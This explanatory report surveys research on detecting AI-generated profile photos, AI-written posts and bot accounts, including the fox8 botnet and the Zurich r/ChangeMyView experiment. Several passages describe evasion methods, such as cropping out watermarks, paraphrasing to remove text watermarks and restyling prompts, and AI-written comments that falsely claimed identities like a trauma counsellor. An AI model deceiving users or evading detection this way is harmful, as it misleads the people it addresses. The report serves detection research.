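General-purpose image detectors learn from examples of real and generated pictures instead of relying on one known quirk. Resizing and compression remove some of the fine detail these detectors use. Ricker and colleagues tested three published detectors on StyleGAN2 faces and real photographs, before and after Twitter had processed them. AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.92 for the best detector, from 0.95 to 0.73 for the second and from 0.83 to 0.64 for the third. A network they trained on processed pictures scored above 0.999. Developers can therefore manage the effects of compression if they know the platform and the generator in advance.

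Anyone checking a profile photo now seldom knows which generator might have made it. According to the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a classifier trained on GAN images often fails on diffusion images, and retraining it on diffusion images does not make it reliable on GANs or even on other diffusion models. In *TrueFake* (2025), researchers shared 180,000 images on Facebook, X and Telegram and tested five recent detectors on them. After sharing, all five caught fewer fakes and wrongly flagged more real photos. Even the performance of CLIP-D, one of the more robust detectors, fell by close to 10% or more on at least one network for half of the image types.

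A detector can also mistake the file format for a sign of generation. In *TextRich* (2026), which tests detectors on pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the generated images are PNG files and some of the real ones are JPEGs. The best detector did very well on the original files, but JPEG compression lowered its performance more than any other processing tested. The test images are posters and screenshots rather than faces, but profile photos go through the same kind of compression.

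Compression can make real photos look more suspicious too. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that converting real photos to WebP, a common web format, raised their scores under one method by about one standard deviation, while generated images' scores hardly changed. A correction brought the real photos' scores most of the way back to normal, but it also lowered the scores of compressed fakes by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, making them easier to miss.

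*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. It uses 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, most of them connected with news events and false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each label. The test covered 24 detectors, including multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so guessing scores 50%.

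| Detectors | Number | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Multimodal models specialised in forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose multimodal models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The visual detector with the best record on eight other benchmarks averaged 95.0% on them but scored 60.6% on this one. It wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the real photographs but missed 77% of the AI images. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because AUC also fell, by 7 to 45 points across the ten visual detectors.

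These results don't apply directly to profile photos. Some of the pictures are real photographs with one small edit, which is harder to detect than a fully generated face. But the general-purpose models did well partly because they could use facts about the world. One of them, Kimi K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the fire. A portrait of an unknown person offers no such facts to check, so these models may have a smaller advantage over a visual detector there.

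Yu and colleagues also compared whole posts with crops that showed only the picture. With the crops, the share of AI images detected rose by 5 percentage points for visual detectors and fell by 13 for general-purpose models, which had been using captions and visible watermarks. A moderator should therefore give a visual detector only the picture, in the best copy available, and give a general-purpose model the whole profile.

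Some of the loss comes from poor design choices that developers can correct. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) tested detectors on 10,000 real and generated images from four social platforms and improved AUC by an average of 26.87% across four types of detector. One problem it identifies is that detectors usually work on 224-by-224-pixel images, while pictures online can be several megapixels. Correcting this helps less with profile photos, since the copies Twitter served were only 400 pixels wide.

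Even the best result in the table is not accurate enough for automatic screening. If 0.052% of profile photos were synthetic, as in 2023, a detector with Gemini's error rates would wrongly flag about 50 real photos for every synthetic face it caught. The share is probably higher now, but outsiders can no longer easily measure it.

### What people can see

Early studies found that people were poor at spotting AI-generated faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in Nightingale and Farid (2022) were right about 50% of the time on GAN faces, no better than guessing, and 59% of the time after training. Recent experiments mostly show that faces from newer generators are easier to spot than those from older ones.

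Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed each of 524 participants faces from one of five generators, mixed with an equal number of real photographs. Half of the questions showed one face at a time, as on a profile page. The participants then watched a short training video and practised, either on flaws common to many generators or on those of their assigned generator.

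| Generator | Accuracy before and after general training | Accuracy before and after training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5%, then 67.6% | 58.0%, then 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3%, then 72.0% | 65.1%, then 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD, a newer GAN | 72.8%, then 77.3% | 70.0%, then 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0%, then 81.2% | 89.4%, then 97.4% |
| GPT-5 image generation | 75.1%, then 75.7% | 82.0%, then 93.9% |

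The diffusion and GPT-5 faces were easier to spot because they often look too perfect, and people notice that at once. GAN faces have smaller faults that are hard to see without knowing where to look. More than half of the GAN faces with earrings or glasses, for example, had earrings or frames that didn't match from left to right. Guo and colleagues found no such mismatch in their GPT-5 faces, so advice to look for odd earrings is out of date for that generator. Smooth hair and oversimplified backgrounds were more common in the GPT-5 faces.

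Training on the right generator worked best, but a moderator who looks at a suspicious profile doesn't know which generator made the photo. The general training, which is closer to that situation, left accuracy on GPT-5 faces almost unchanged and made people worse on Stable Diffusion, because they began to judge real photographs to be fake. The 342 participants who returned five months later had not become significantly less accurate.

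Rehman and colleagues found the same side effect. After training, the 95 participants they trained caught 79% of synthetic faces, up from 57%, but their accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%, so overall accuracy rose by less than four points. Before training, they had caught only 25% of the GAN faces but 89% of the diffusion faces. The experiment used only eight pictures of each kind, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large and matches what Guo and colleagues found.

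People who are unusually good at recognising faces, known as super-recognisers, are better than others at spotting AI-generated ones. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that super-recognisers caught 41% of StyleGAN3 faces without training, and a separate group of them caught 64% after about five minutes of training. Untrained ordinary participants caught 31% and rated the synthetic faces as real more often than the actual photographs. Training only raised the ordinary participants' rate to 51%, about the level of guessing. This is much worse than Guo and colleagues' result for the same generator, perhaps partly because Gray and colleagues left out faces with hats or glasses, which GANs often get wrong.

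The highest scores come from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. Their 1,664 participants averaged 85.2% accuracy at telling real photographs from portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. However, two-thirds of the pictures in the pool were generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Participants on phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than those on computers. Accuracy also fell with age, by about 0.6 points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers.

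Accuracy is probably lower on real profiles. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura, 2025) collected almost 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people and found that accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, how long people could look and whether a person had selected the generated images. An operator needs only one good face per account and can discard the rest. Guo and colleagues showed faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but profile pictures are much smaller and most people see them as thumbnails. Some of the skin patterns that identify StyleGAN3 faces are visible only under magnification.

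Generated images of real people may be even harder to spot. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reached the conclusion in its title using celebrity pictures generated with ChatGPT and DALL·E, even though participants saw them at a good size and could not use phones. This result is more relevant to accounts that impersonate a known person than to accounts with invented identities.

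### Marks that generators leave

Detectors and people both infer from a picture's appearance that it is synthetic, whereas a provenance mark records its origin. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to an image file, which can include the camera or program that produced the picture and any later edits. SynthID, a Google system, instead slightly changes the pixels in a way that Google's software can recognise later.

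Whether a mark survives an upload depends on where it is stored. A C2PA record is stored in the file separately from the visible picture, so it is lost if a platform saves a new copy without it or a user takes a screenshot. A pixel watermark is part of the picture itself, and Google designed its SynthID watermark to withstand ordinary compression and cropping. Guo and colleagues note that images often lose their labels as people screenshot, crop and repost them. But some watermarks do last, as in one of Yu and colleagues' cases, where a published investigation had reported a watermark in a picture of a hospital arrival that was already circulating on social media.

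Visible marks are the easiest to remove. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected one picture, citing the watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora. After the researchers cropped the watermark out, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. Yang and colleagues found visible watermarks that operators had left on some of the GAN faces in their collection.

A mark is better evidence of AI involvement than a detector's score, though it may mean only that the owner used an AI tool to tidy up the background of a real portrait. The absence of a mark proves very little, because an operator can use a model that doesn't add one, and most genuine profile photos have none either.

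### What a synthetic face proves

Even a certain result shows only whether AI made the photo. Someone who posts about an illness or hides from a violent former partner may choose a synthetic face for privacy. Others use a generator to turn their selfies into a business portrait. Ricker and colleagues say that a generated photo does not necessarily make an account fake.

A generated face was still useful evidence of a fake account in 2023. Nine months after the study, Twitter had suspended 52% of the accounts with generated faces and only 5% of a comparison group of equal size. Suspension is an imperfect measure of fakery, and the 52% includes accounts from some very large spam networks. A generated face should become weaker evidence as more ordinary people use AI portraits.

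A stolen photo passes every test for synthesis because it is real, and a C2PA record from a real camera would not change that. The Rome bots and many accounts in the fox8 botnet used stolen photos. A reverse image search is the right check for these, and it is also worth running on a face that looks synthetic. In the largest English-language spam network that Ricker and colleagues found, 99% of the 1,579 accounts had a picture that also appeared on another account in their set of generated faces. When dozens of accounts with different names share a face, a moderator no longer needs to know whether it is synthetic, though a match between only two accounts might mean that two people bought the same stock face.

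## Checking the writing

The fox8 bots gave themselves away in their writing, because the software that ran them posted ChatGPT's apologetic refusals as tweets.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model". They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts and checked 100 of the accounts by hand. Seventy-six probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that an account is a bot. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of these sites, and the botnet is named after one of them.

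The accounts looked ordinary. On average they had 74 followers, followed 140 accounts and had posted about 150 tweets. Most were more than seven years old. About a quarter of their posts were original tweets, and the rest were replies, retweets and quotes. Most of what they promoted related to cryptocurrency, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

Yang and Menczer found 1,205 bot tweets whose wording showed that a chatbot had written them. In 81% of them, ChatGPT had refused to write something harmful or abusive. In another 12%, the operator had asked for something ChatGPT couldn't do, such as opening a particular tweet. Harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal, so these figures don't describe the botnet's normal output.

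To test detectors, the researchers added 1,140 genuine accounts from four collections whose tweets dated from years before ChatGPT. They call the combined dataset fox8-23. Botometer, which at the time scored accounts from 0 to 5, rated almost all the bots below 2.5, so its recall was close to zero. Its makers had trained that version before ChatGPT came out, and the bots behaved similarly to real users.

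GPTZero, a commercial tool for recognising AI-written text, did no better. It needs at least 250 characters, so the researchers joined each account's tweets together. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, including those for the leaked apologies.

OpenAI's own text classifier, released in January 2023, scored text from 0 to 100. It also failed on the joined tweets but showed some promise when the researchers gave it one tweet at a time. The leaked apologies mostly scored very high, and the bots' other tweets scored anywhere from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the scores of each account's tweets, which gave a mean of 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for the genuine accounts. A threshold of 52.7 gave the best F1, 0.84.

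Despite that respectable F1, the method probably misclassified about a third of the genuine accounts as bots. If the accounts' averages followed bell curves, 34% of genuine accounts (standard deviation 9.7) and about 97% of bots (standard deviation 2.6) were above the 52.7 threshold. These rates give an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced dataset, the same as the published figure.

Yang and Menczer then tried the threshold on a random sample of accounts that had tweeted during one week in May 2023. Of the 1,986 accounts with at least one suitable English tweet, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious, and they couldn't be sure that a language model had written those accounts' posts.

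The classifier probably flagged about a third of genuine accounts in the laboratory too, so it had not become much worse outside it. But half the accounts in fox8-23 were bots, compared with very few in the random sample, so a larger share of the accounts it flagged in the random sample were genuine. Very short tweets explain some of the extra false alarms. The tweets "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, and some accounts' averages were based on only one or two such tweets.

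### How text detectors work

Statistical tests don't need any examples of AI-written text. They run a post through a language model and record how probable the model rates each token. Chatbots' preference for probable words raises these figures, but a raw average is misleading because some subjects are predictable whoever writes about them. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the best-known tests, therefore compares each token with the alternatives at the same position:

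$$D = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\log p(x_t) - \mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the token that appears at position $t$, given the words before it. $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of the tokens the model might have produced there. AI-written text usually gets a higher $D$ than human text.

Binoculars makes a similar correction with two related models. It uses the first model to calculate how improbable the text's words are on average, then divides that by the first model's average for the words the second model would have chosen. A low ratio suggests AI. GECScore uses a language model to correct the text's grammar and measures how much changes, because people usually make more mistakes than chatbots.

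Such tests are useful when there are no labelled examples from the platform being studied. For that reason, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used Fast-DetectGPT to study millions of Reddit comments in *Machines in the Crowd?*. They also found that trained classifiers would have been too slow for that many comments.

Developers usually make a trained classifier by adjusting a small language model on thousands of texts labelled as human or AI-written. OpenAI's tool worked this way, and so do GPTZero and its competitor Pangram. A classifier can learn patterns in particular chatbots' writing but, like the image detectors, may fail on text from sources that weren't in its training data. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew its tool because it was unreliable.

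Commercial classifiers have improved a great deal since the fox8 study. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent language models, and neither made a mistake. With samples of 200, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two companies' tools on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of them, so the tools made at least 118 mistakes between them. In 108 of those cases, Pangram labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human.

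Developers can also watermark text, as Google does with images. In one design, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each token. The program then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose from one half, the "green" tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. Ordinary text should be about half green, so a large excess indicates a watermark.

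Checking for a watermark works only if the developer shares a way to do it. Yang and Menczer point out that operators can remove the watermark from models they run themselves, and that paraphrasing makes it much harder to detect.

### Why short posts defeat them

If a watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 70%, a 20-token post would have about 14 green tokens, but about one in 17 human posts of that length would have at least that many by chance. A 200-token post would have about 140, and only about one in 100 million human posts of that length would have at least that many by chance.

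The other methods have the same problem. As a post gets longer, the difference between AI and human text grows in proportion to its length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. If the scores of both kinds of text follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of words, $d$ is the average difference per word in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $d$ is 0.2, the AUC is 0.67 for a 10-word post, 0.84 for 50 words and 0.99 for 250 words. Real words are not independent of one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

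The wording of some short posts gives detectors no evidence of whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Both would write "thank you" the same way, for example.

For this reason, most tools set a minimum length. OpenAI's web page required 1,000 characters, while an ordinary tweet has at most 280. Pangram's social-media study left out posts of fewer than 50 words. La Cava and colleagues scored only texts of at least 250 tokens, which left 9.0 million of the 38.1 million Reddit comments they collected. The fox8 results show that joining an account's posts to reach the minimum is not reliable. Yang and Menczer suspect that the joined text misled OpenAI's classifier because ChatGPT had not written it in one session.

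### Training on imitations of real users

Trokhymovych and colleagues argue that detectors do badly on social media partly because of their training data. Most datasets contain AI text made by rephrasing existing posts or writing on a set topic, whereas a bot operator would want posts that sound like a particular person joining a particular conversation. The team therefore had language models imitate real users.

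The researchers started with 73,521 messages by 6,326 people on Reddit and Telegram. For each person, a language model wrote a short description based on past conversations. Another model then wrote a reply in that person's style, at the point in a thread where the person had actually replied. The researchers used two models of very different sizes for the replies, and gave each one similar past threads for only some of them. They also removed obvious typographical signs of AI. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages in 17 languages.

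The researchers trained four classifiers on these pairs, set some users aside for testing, and compared the classifiers with existing tools. They also tested all the detectors on fox8-23, which none had been trained on. The table gives each detector's AUC. The last column uses the average score of an account's posts.

| Detector | Imitation data, single post | fox8-23, single post | fox8-23, whole account |
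|---|---|---|---|
| GECScore | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.681 | 0.543 | 0.672 |
| OSM-Det, an existing classifier | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial, an older dataset | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| New classifier using linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| New classifier based on mBERT | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
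| New classifier based on Gemma 3 | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| New classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |

The existing tools score between 0.54 and 0.62 on single fox8 posts, not much better than guessing. The three new classifiers built on language models score about 0.72, a real improvement but still too low for judging a single post.

All the trained classifiers did much better on data similar to their training data. On such data, OSM-Det scored 0.999 and the MultiSocial classifier scored 0.974. The new classifiers had an advantage on the imitation data because the test posts came from the same two generators and the same channels as the training posts. Their fox8 scores therefore better indicate how they would do on an unfamiliar botnet.

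The researchers also measured how the AUC changes with the post's length, the generator's size and the user information it was given. The table compares Fast-DetectGPT with the XLM-RoBERTa classifier on single posts from the imitation data.

| Posts tested | Fast-DetectGPT | XLM-RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 0.620 | 0.920 |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.673 | 0.976 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.781 | 0.990 |
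| By Gemma, with 8 billion parameters | 0.737 | 0.978 |
| By Qwen, with 235 billion parameters | 0.629 | 0.961 |
| Written without the user's similar past threads | 0.693 | 0.986 |
| Written with them | 0.669 | 0.953 |

Every tool found the larger generator's text harder to detect. The MultiSocial classifier's AUC fell the most, from 0.812 to 0.596. Imitations were also harder to detect when the generator had the person's past threads, probably because threads show how someone writes better than a short description can. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier scored at least 0.93 in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 0.733 in Chinese.

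The classifier that scored an AUC of 0.920 on posts under 50 characters had been trained on many short posts by the same two generators. Even small patterns in a generator's writing help a detector that has been trained to find them. As with photos, a moderator would seldom know which generator to expect, so this result does not contradict the argument about short posts.

Trokhymovych and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about the fox8-23 results. The dataset dates from before AI writing reached its current quality, and it contains only bots that revealed themselves, which were probably easier to spot than others. A detector that does well on fox8-23 could therefore do much worse on a current botnet. The labels are also uncertain, since Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote every post by the bots. Any posts it didn't write would make the single-post scores look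 worse than they should.

### From one post to a whole account

Averaging scores across each account's posts greatly improved every detector. The mBERT classifier's AUC rose from 0.720 on single posts to 0.989 on accounts, because random errors partly cancel out when an account has many posts.

The formula for post length can also predict this effect, with $n$ now standing for the number of posts and $d$ for the average difference per post. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.82 standard deviations. If an account's posts were independent, averaging 20 of them would increase that difference to

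$$0.82 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 3.7$$

standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.995. The observed figure for 20 posts was about 0.97.

The likely explanation for the gap is that posts by the same account resemble one another. Someone who writes in complete, formal sentences may get a high score on almost every post, and averaging doesn't correct an error that keeps recurring. The same is true of a bot with a casual style that always scores low. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the scores of two posts from the same account, $n$ posts contain about as much information as

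$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of only 0.05 is enough to explain the result. Twenty posts are then worth about ten.

| Posts averaged | AUC if posts were independent | AUC with a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 100 | Over 0.999 | 0.99 |

The value for 100 posts is close to the 0.989 the researchers found using all of an account's posts. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of posts would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. The correlation is estimated from a single point on a curve, and the scores may not follow bell curves, so other factors could explain part of the gap.

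The Gemma 3 results show how much repeated errors matter. The Gemma 3 classifier did as well as the mBERT classifier on single posts, scoring 0.722, so a buyer who compared them only on single posts would have seen no difference. On accounts, however, it reached only 0.941. By the same calculation, all of an account's posts together gave the mBERT classifier as much information as about 15 independent posts, but gave the Gemma 3 classifier only as much as 7.

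Averaging can also exaggerate how well a detector recognises AI. The fox8 bots' tweets were from 2023 and mostly about cryptocurrency, while the genuine accounts' tweets were several years older and covered other subjects. If a classifier responds even slightly to the subject or the period, averaging will strengthen that effect as well.

An AUC of 0.97 still allows many false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 95% of the bots based on 20 posts would also flag about 15% of genuine accounts. With an AUC of 0.989, it would flag about 6%. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any decision to punish a user.

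### How well readers do

Human readers can check things a text detector ignores, such as whether a reply makes sense or a life story is consistent. In experiments, this hasn't helped them much.

In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* (2024), people discussed politics with bots on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network. Participants knew some accounts were bots. After each of three four-day rounds, they said which accounts they thought were bots, and they were wrong 58% of the time. The bots used GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2, and the choice of model made little difference, although Llama 2 was the smallest.

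That result is worse than tossing a coin, but the experiment was unusually difficult. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), the 36 human participants also played assigned characters, with descriptions in the same form as the bots' instructions. The bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 posts (85%), so anyone who assumed most users were human would usually be wrong.

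Radivojevic and colleagues then showed threads from the experiment to 1,095 people who had not taken part. Each person saw two threads and selected the replies they thought bots had written. Their accuracy was also 42%, mainly because they mistook bots for people. Only 54 participants judged all five replies correctly in one of their threads, and two did so in both. If they had all tossed a coin for each reply, about 66 would have got one thread right and one would have got both.

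The participants said they looked for a lack of emotion, a formal tone, and odd grammar, emojis or hashtags. An operator can change all of these by asking the model for a different style.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used whole Reddit conversations instead of single posts. Participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, and longer conversations were not significantly easier to judge. Some participants noticed that the AI users agreed with one another too much. A moderator can look for this when several suspicious accounts appear in the same thread.

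In the largest test outside a laboratory, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025 without the readers' consent. This Reddit community has almost 4 million users, who invite others to argue against their opinions. The original poster awards a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind.

According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it. In one condition the models also used the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. These personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments written without this information and 3% for human comments. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061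 posts answered by then, because the team excluded posts that were later deleted.

According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. That is striking in a community whose members examine arguments closely, but it is weaker evidence than a detection test, because nobody had asked them to look for bots and some may have suspected them without saying so. The accounts were also not fully automated, since a researcher approved every comment.

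Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) report in *How Far Did They Go?* that moderators learned about the experiment only in March 2025, when the researchers told them. Reddit then banned the accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released, fewer than the 1,783 given in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or personal experience, such as working as a trauma counsellor. Compared with human comments in the same community, the AI comments appealed to authority more often, disagreed more, and relied more on outside sources than on experience. These differences are visible across hundreds of comments, but many people cite sources when they argue, so a moderator could not have identified an individual comment as AI-written on that basis.

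The comments had a median length of 226 words, which is long enough for current text detectors. A platform could therefore have checked these accounts with a text detector, which would not have worked on the fox8 bots' tweets.

### Genuine users who write with AI

AI-written text is weaker evidence that an account is fake when many genuine users also write with AI, as a shop owner does when she has ChatGPT word her posts. On some platforms, a large share of genuine users now do this.

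*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) used EditLens, a classifier that Pangram helped develop, to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. EditLens sorts texts into four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. It classed 23.2% of these posts as AI-generated, but also 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT, which must be false positives. If its false positive rate has stayed the same, at least 18% of the recent posts were AI-generated.

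That figure does not include posts that AI only edited, which are probably common. EditLens rated 15% of the recent posts as human-written, compared with 42% of the older ones. The researchers used only posts of at least 50 words, so the result may not apply to shorter ones.

Average scores also differed by country, from 0.48 in Britain and 0.49 in the United States to 0.59 in Brazil. People in Brazil may use AI more, perhaps to write in a second language, or the classifier may be less accurate on their writing. Either way, a moderator who treats a high score as a sign of a fake account will flag genuine users more often in some countries than in others.

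Genuine users also have a reason to keep using AI. Wu and colleagues found that posts with higher AI scores received slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. They could not show that AI caused the difference, most of which was associated with the posts' length and lack of links.

In July 2026, Pangram published data on 1,002,627 posts that users of its browser extension had seen on five platforms. The table shows the percentage of these posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, as The Decoder reported.

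| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The share of AI-generated text also varies by type of post. PPC Land (2026) reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies in the data were human-written, while 11.6% of the posts that started a thread were AI-generated.

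Pangram sells AI detection, and the data depend entirely on its classifier. The company estimates that the classifier wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The users of Pangram's extension are also not typical. Its chief executive, Max Spero, thinks the true shares are higher, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text.

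La Cava and colleagues, who studied Reddit from 2022 to 2024, found much less AI text than there is in the Pangram data. It was marginal overall but reached 8.5% of the comments they scored in r/teenagers in February 2023. They counted only texts that Fast-DetectGPT rated at least 99% likely to be AI-generated, so they probably missed many. The Pangram data are newer and come from a different method, so the difference between the two studies doesn't measure how much AI writing has increased.

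None of these studies checked which accounts were genuine. Some of the AI text certainly came from fake accounts, but most of it probably didn't. LinkedIn, where most people post under their own names, has far more AI text than Reddit, where most are anonymous. Until recently, LinkedIn also offered an AI writing tool in the box where users write their posts.

AI text is therefore stronger evidence of a fake account on some platforms than on others. Suppose that 90% of the posts by fake accounts are AI-written, that Pangram's figures describe genuine users, and that a detector makes no mistakes. For posts of 50 to 250 words, AI text would be 30 times as common among fakes as among genuine users on Reddit, 10 times as common on X, but only 3 times as common on LinkedIn. For longer LinkedIn posts, it would be little more than twice as common, so a moderator could infer very little from it about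 who runs the account.

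## Checking account history, networks and coordination

A language model that writes a fake account's posts can't change the date the account opened or make strangers follow it. Detectors that check an account's history and connections should therefore lose less accuracy because of generative AI than detectors that analyze its posts. The size of this advantage depends on how easily operators can obtain accounts that already have a history.

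### How much history gives away

Katyal tested the argument on 2,432 Twitter accounts. Reviewers had looked at the profiles and labelled 1,387 of them human and 1,045 bot. The history model used 24 features, including the account's age, its posts and new followers per day, and its ratio of accounts followed to followers. The content model used 12 features, such as the number of words, links and hashtags in the biography and in one sample tweet. Both models were random forests.

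| Features | AUC | Bots missed | Human accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.830 | 32.2% | 13.0% |
| History | 0.977 | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| Both | 0.981 | 10.2% | 2.2% |

The AUCs are averages over five rounds, each training the model on four-fifths of the accounts and testing it on the rest. The error rates come from a single test on 730 accounts. Katyal calls the history model "statistically indistinguishable" from the combined one, but a test in the same paper found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The difference in AUC is small, though adding content reduced the number of wrongly flagged human accounts from 14 to 9.

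Account age was the most important feature in the combined model. The bot accounts were 3.9 years old on average, and the human accounts 6.6. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.86, better than all 12 content features together.

Katyal then simulated an operator who rewrites the bots' tweets. A program cut the number of links, hashtags and mentions to levels typical of human tweets, and removed strings of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. On the 730 test accounts, the content model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a more extreme version, the program directly replaced the bots' content values with values drawn from human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The history model's AUC stayed at 0.981 throughout, since none of its features depends on what a tweet says.

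The content model was also weak. It used counts of features in one tweet and a biography, but not the meaning of the words. The classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on imitated users used the text itself and averaged over many posts, and the best reached 0.989 on the fox8 accounts. The datasets are too different for a direct comparison, but Katyal's gap of 0.147 between history and content probably understates how useful content is.

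### Celebrities and strangers

The accounts date from 2017 and 2018, and the human ones were unusually prominent. Twitter had verified 46% of them but only 1% of the bots, at a time when the badge mostly marked public figures. The typical human account had about 9,800 followers and the typical bot about 175. A model trained on these accounts learns in part to tell well-known people from obscure ones, even though most genuine users are obscure.

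Katyal warns that the verification badge is a weaker signal now that X sells it, but this is a minor problem. When Katyal removed all six features that describe how complete a profile is, including the badge, the AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.980. Removing the badge doesn't correct for the presence of famous people in the data, because their follower counts still identify them.

The labels raise a similar doubt. The reviewers judged each account by its profile, where they could see follower counts and empty fields, so a model that uses the same information may partly be learning how the reviewers judge accounts.

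One test suggests that the result doesn't carry over well. Katyal ran the history model on 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-20, and 16 of them scored above 0.5. Bots make up 56% of the labelled accounts in that dataset. If the sample has the same share, the model missed at least 40 of its 56 bots. Katyal found the scores encouraging because the highest-scoring accounts looked like obvious bots, with long numbers in their handles and almost no followers, but any detector would catch accounts like those.

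*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an F1 score of 0.84 on TwiBot-20 for a random forest that uses account data, but only 0.32 on TwiBot-22. Bots are rarer in TwiBot-22, at 14% of accounts, which lowers precision. But a detector with Katyal's error rates would still have an F1 of about 0.84 with that share of bots, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as bots that are harder to tell from people, different features or wrong labels.

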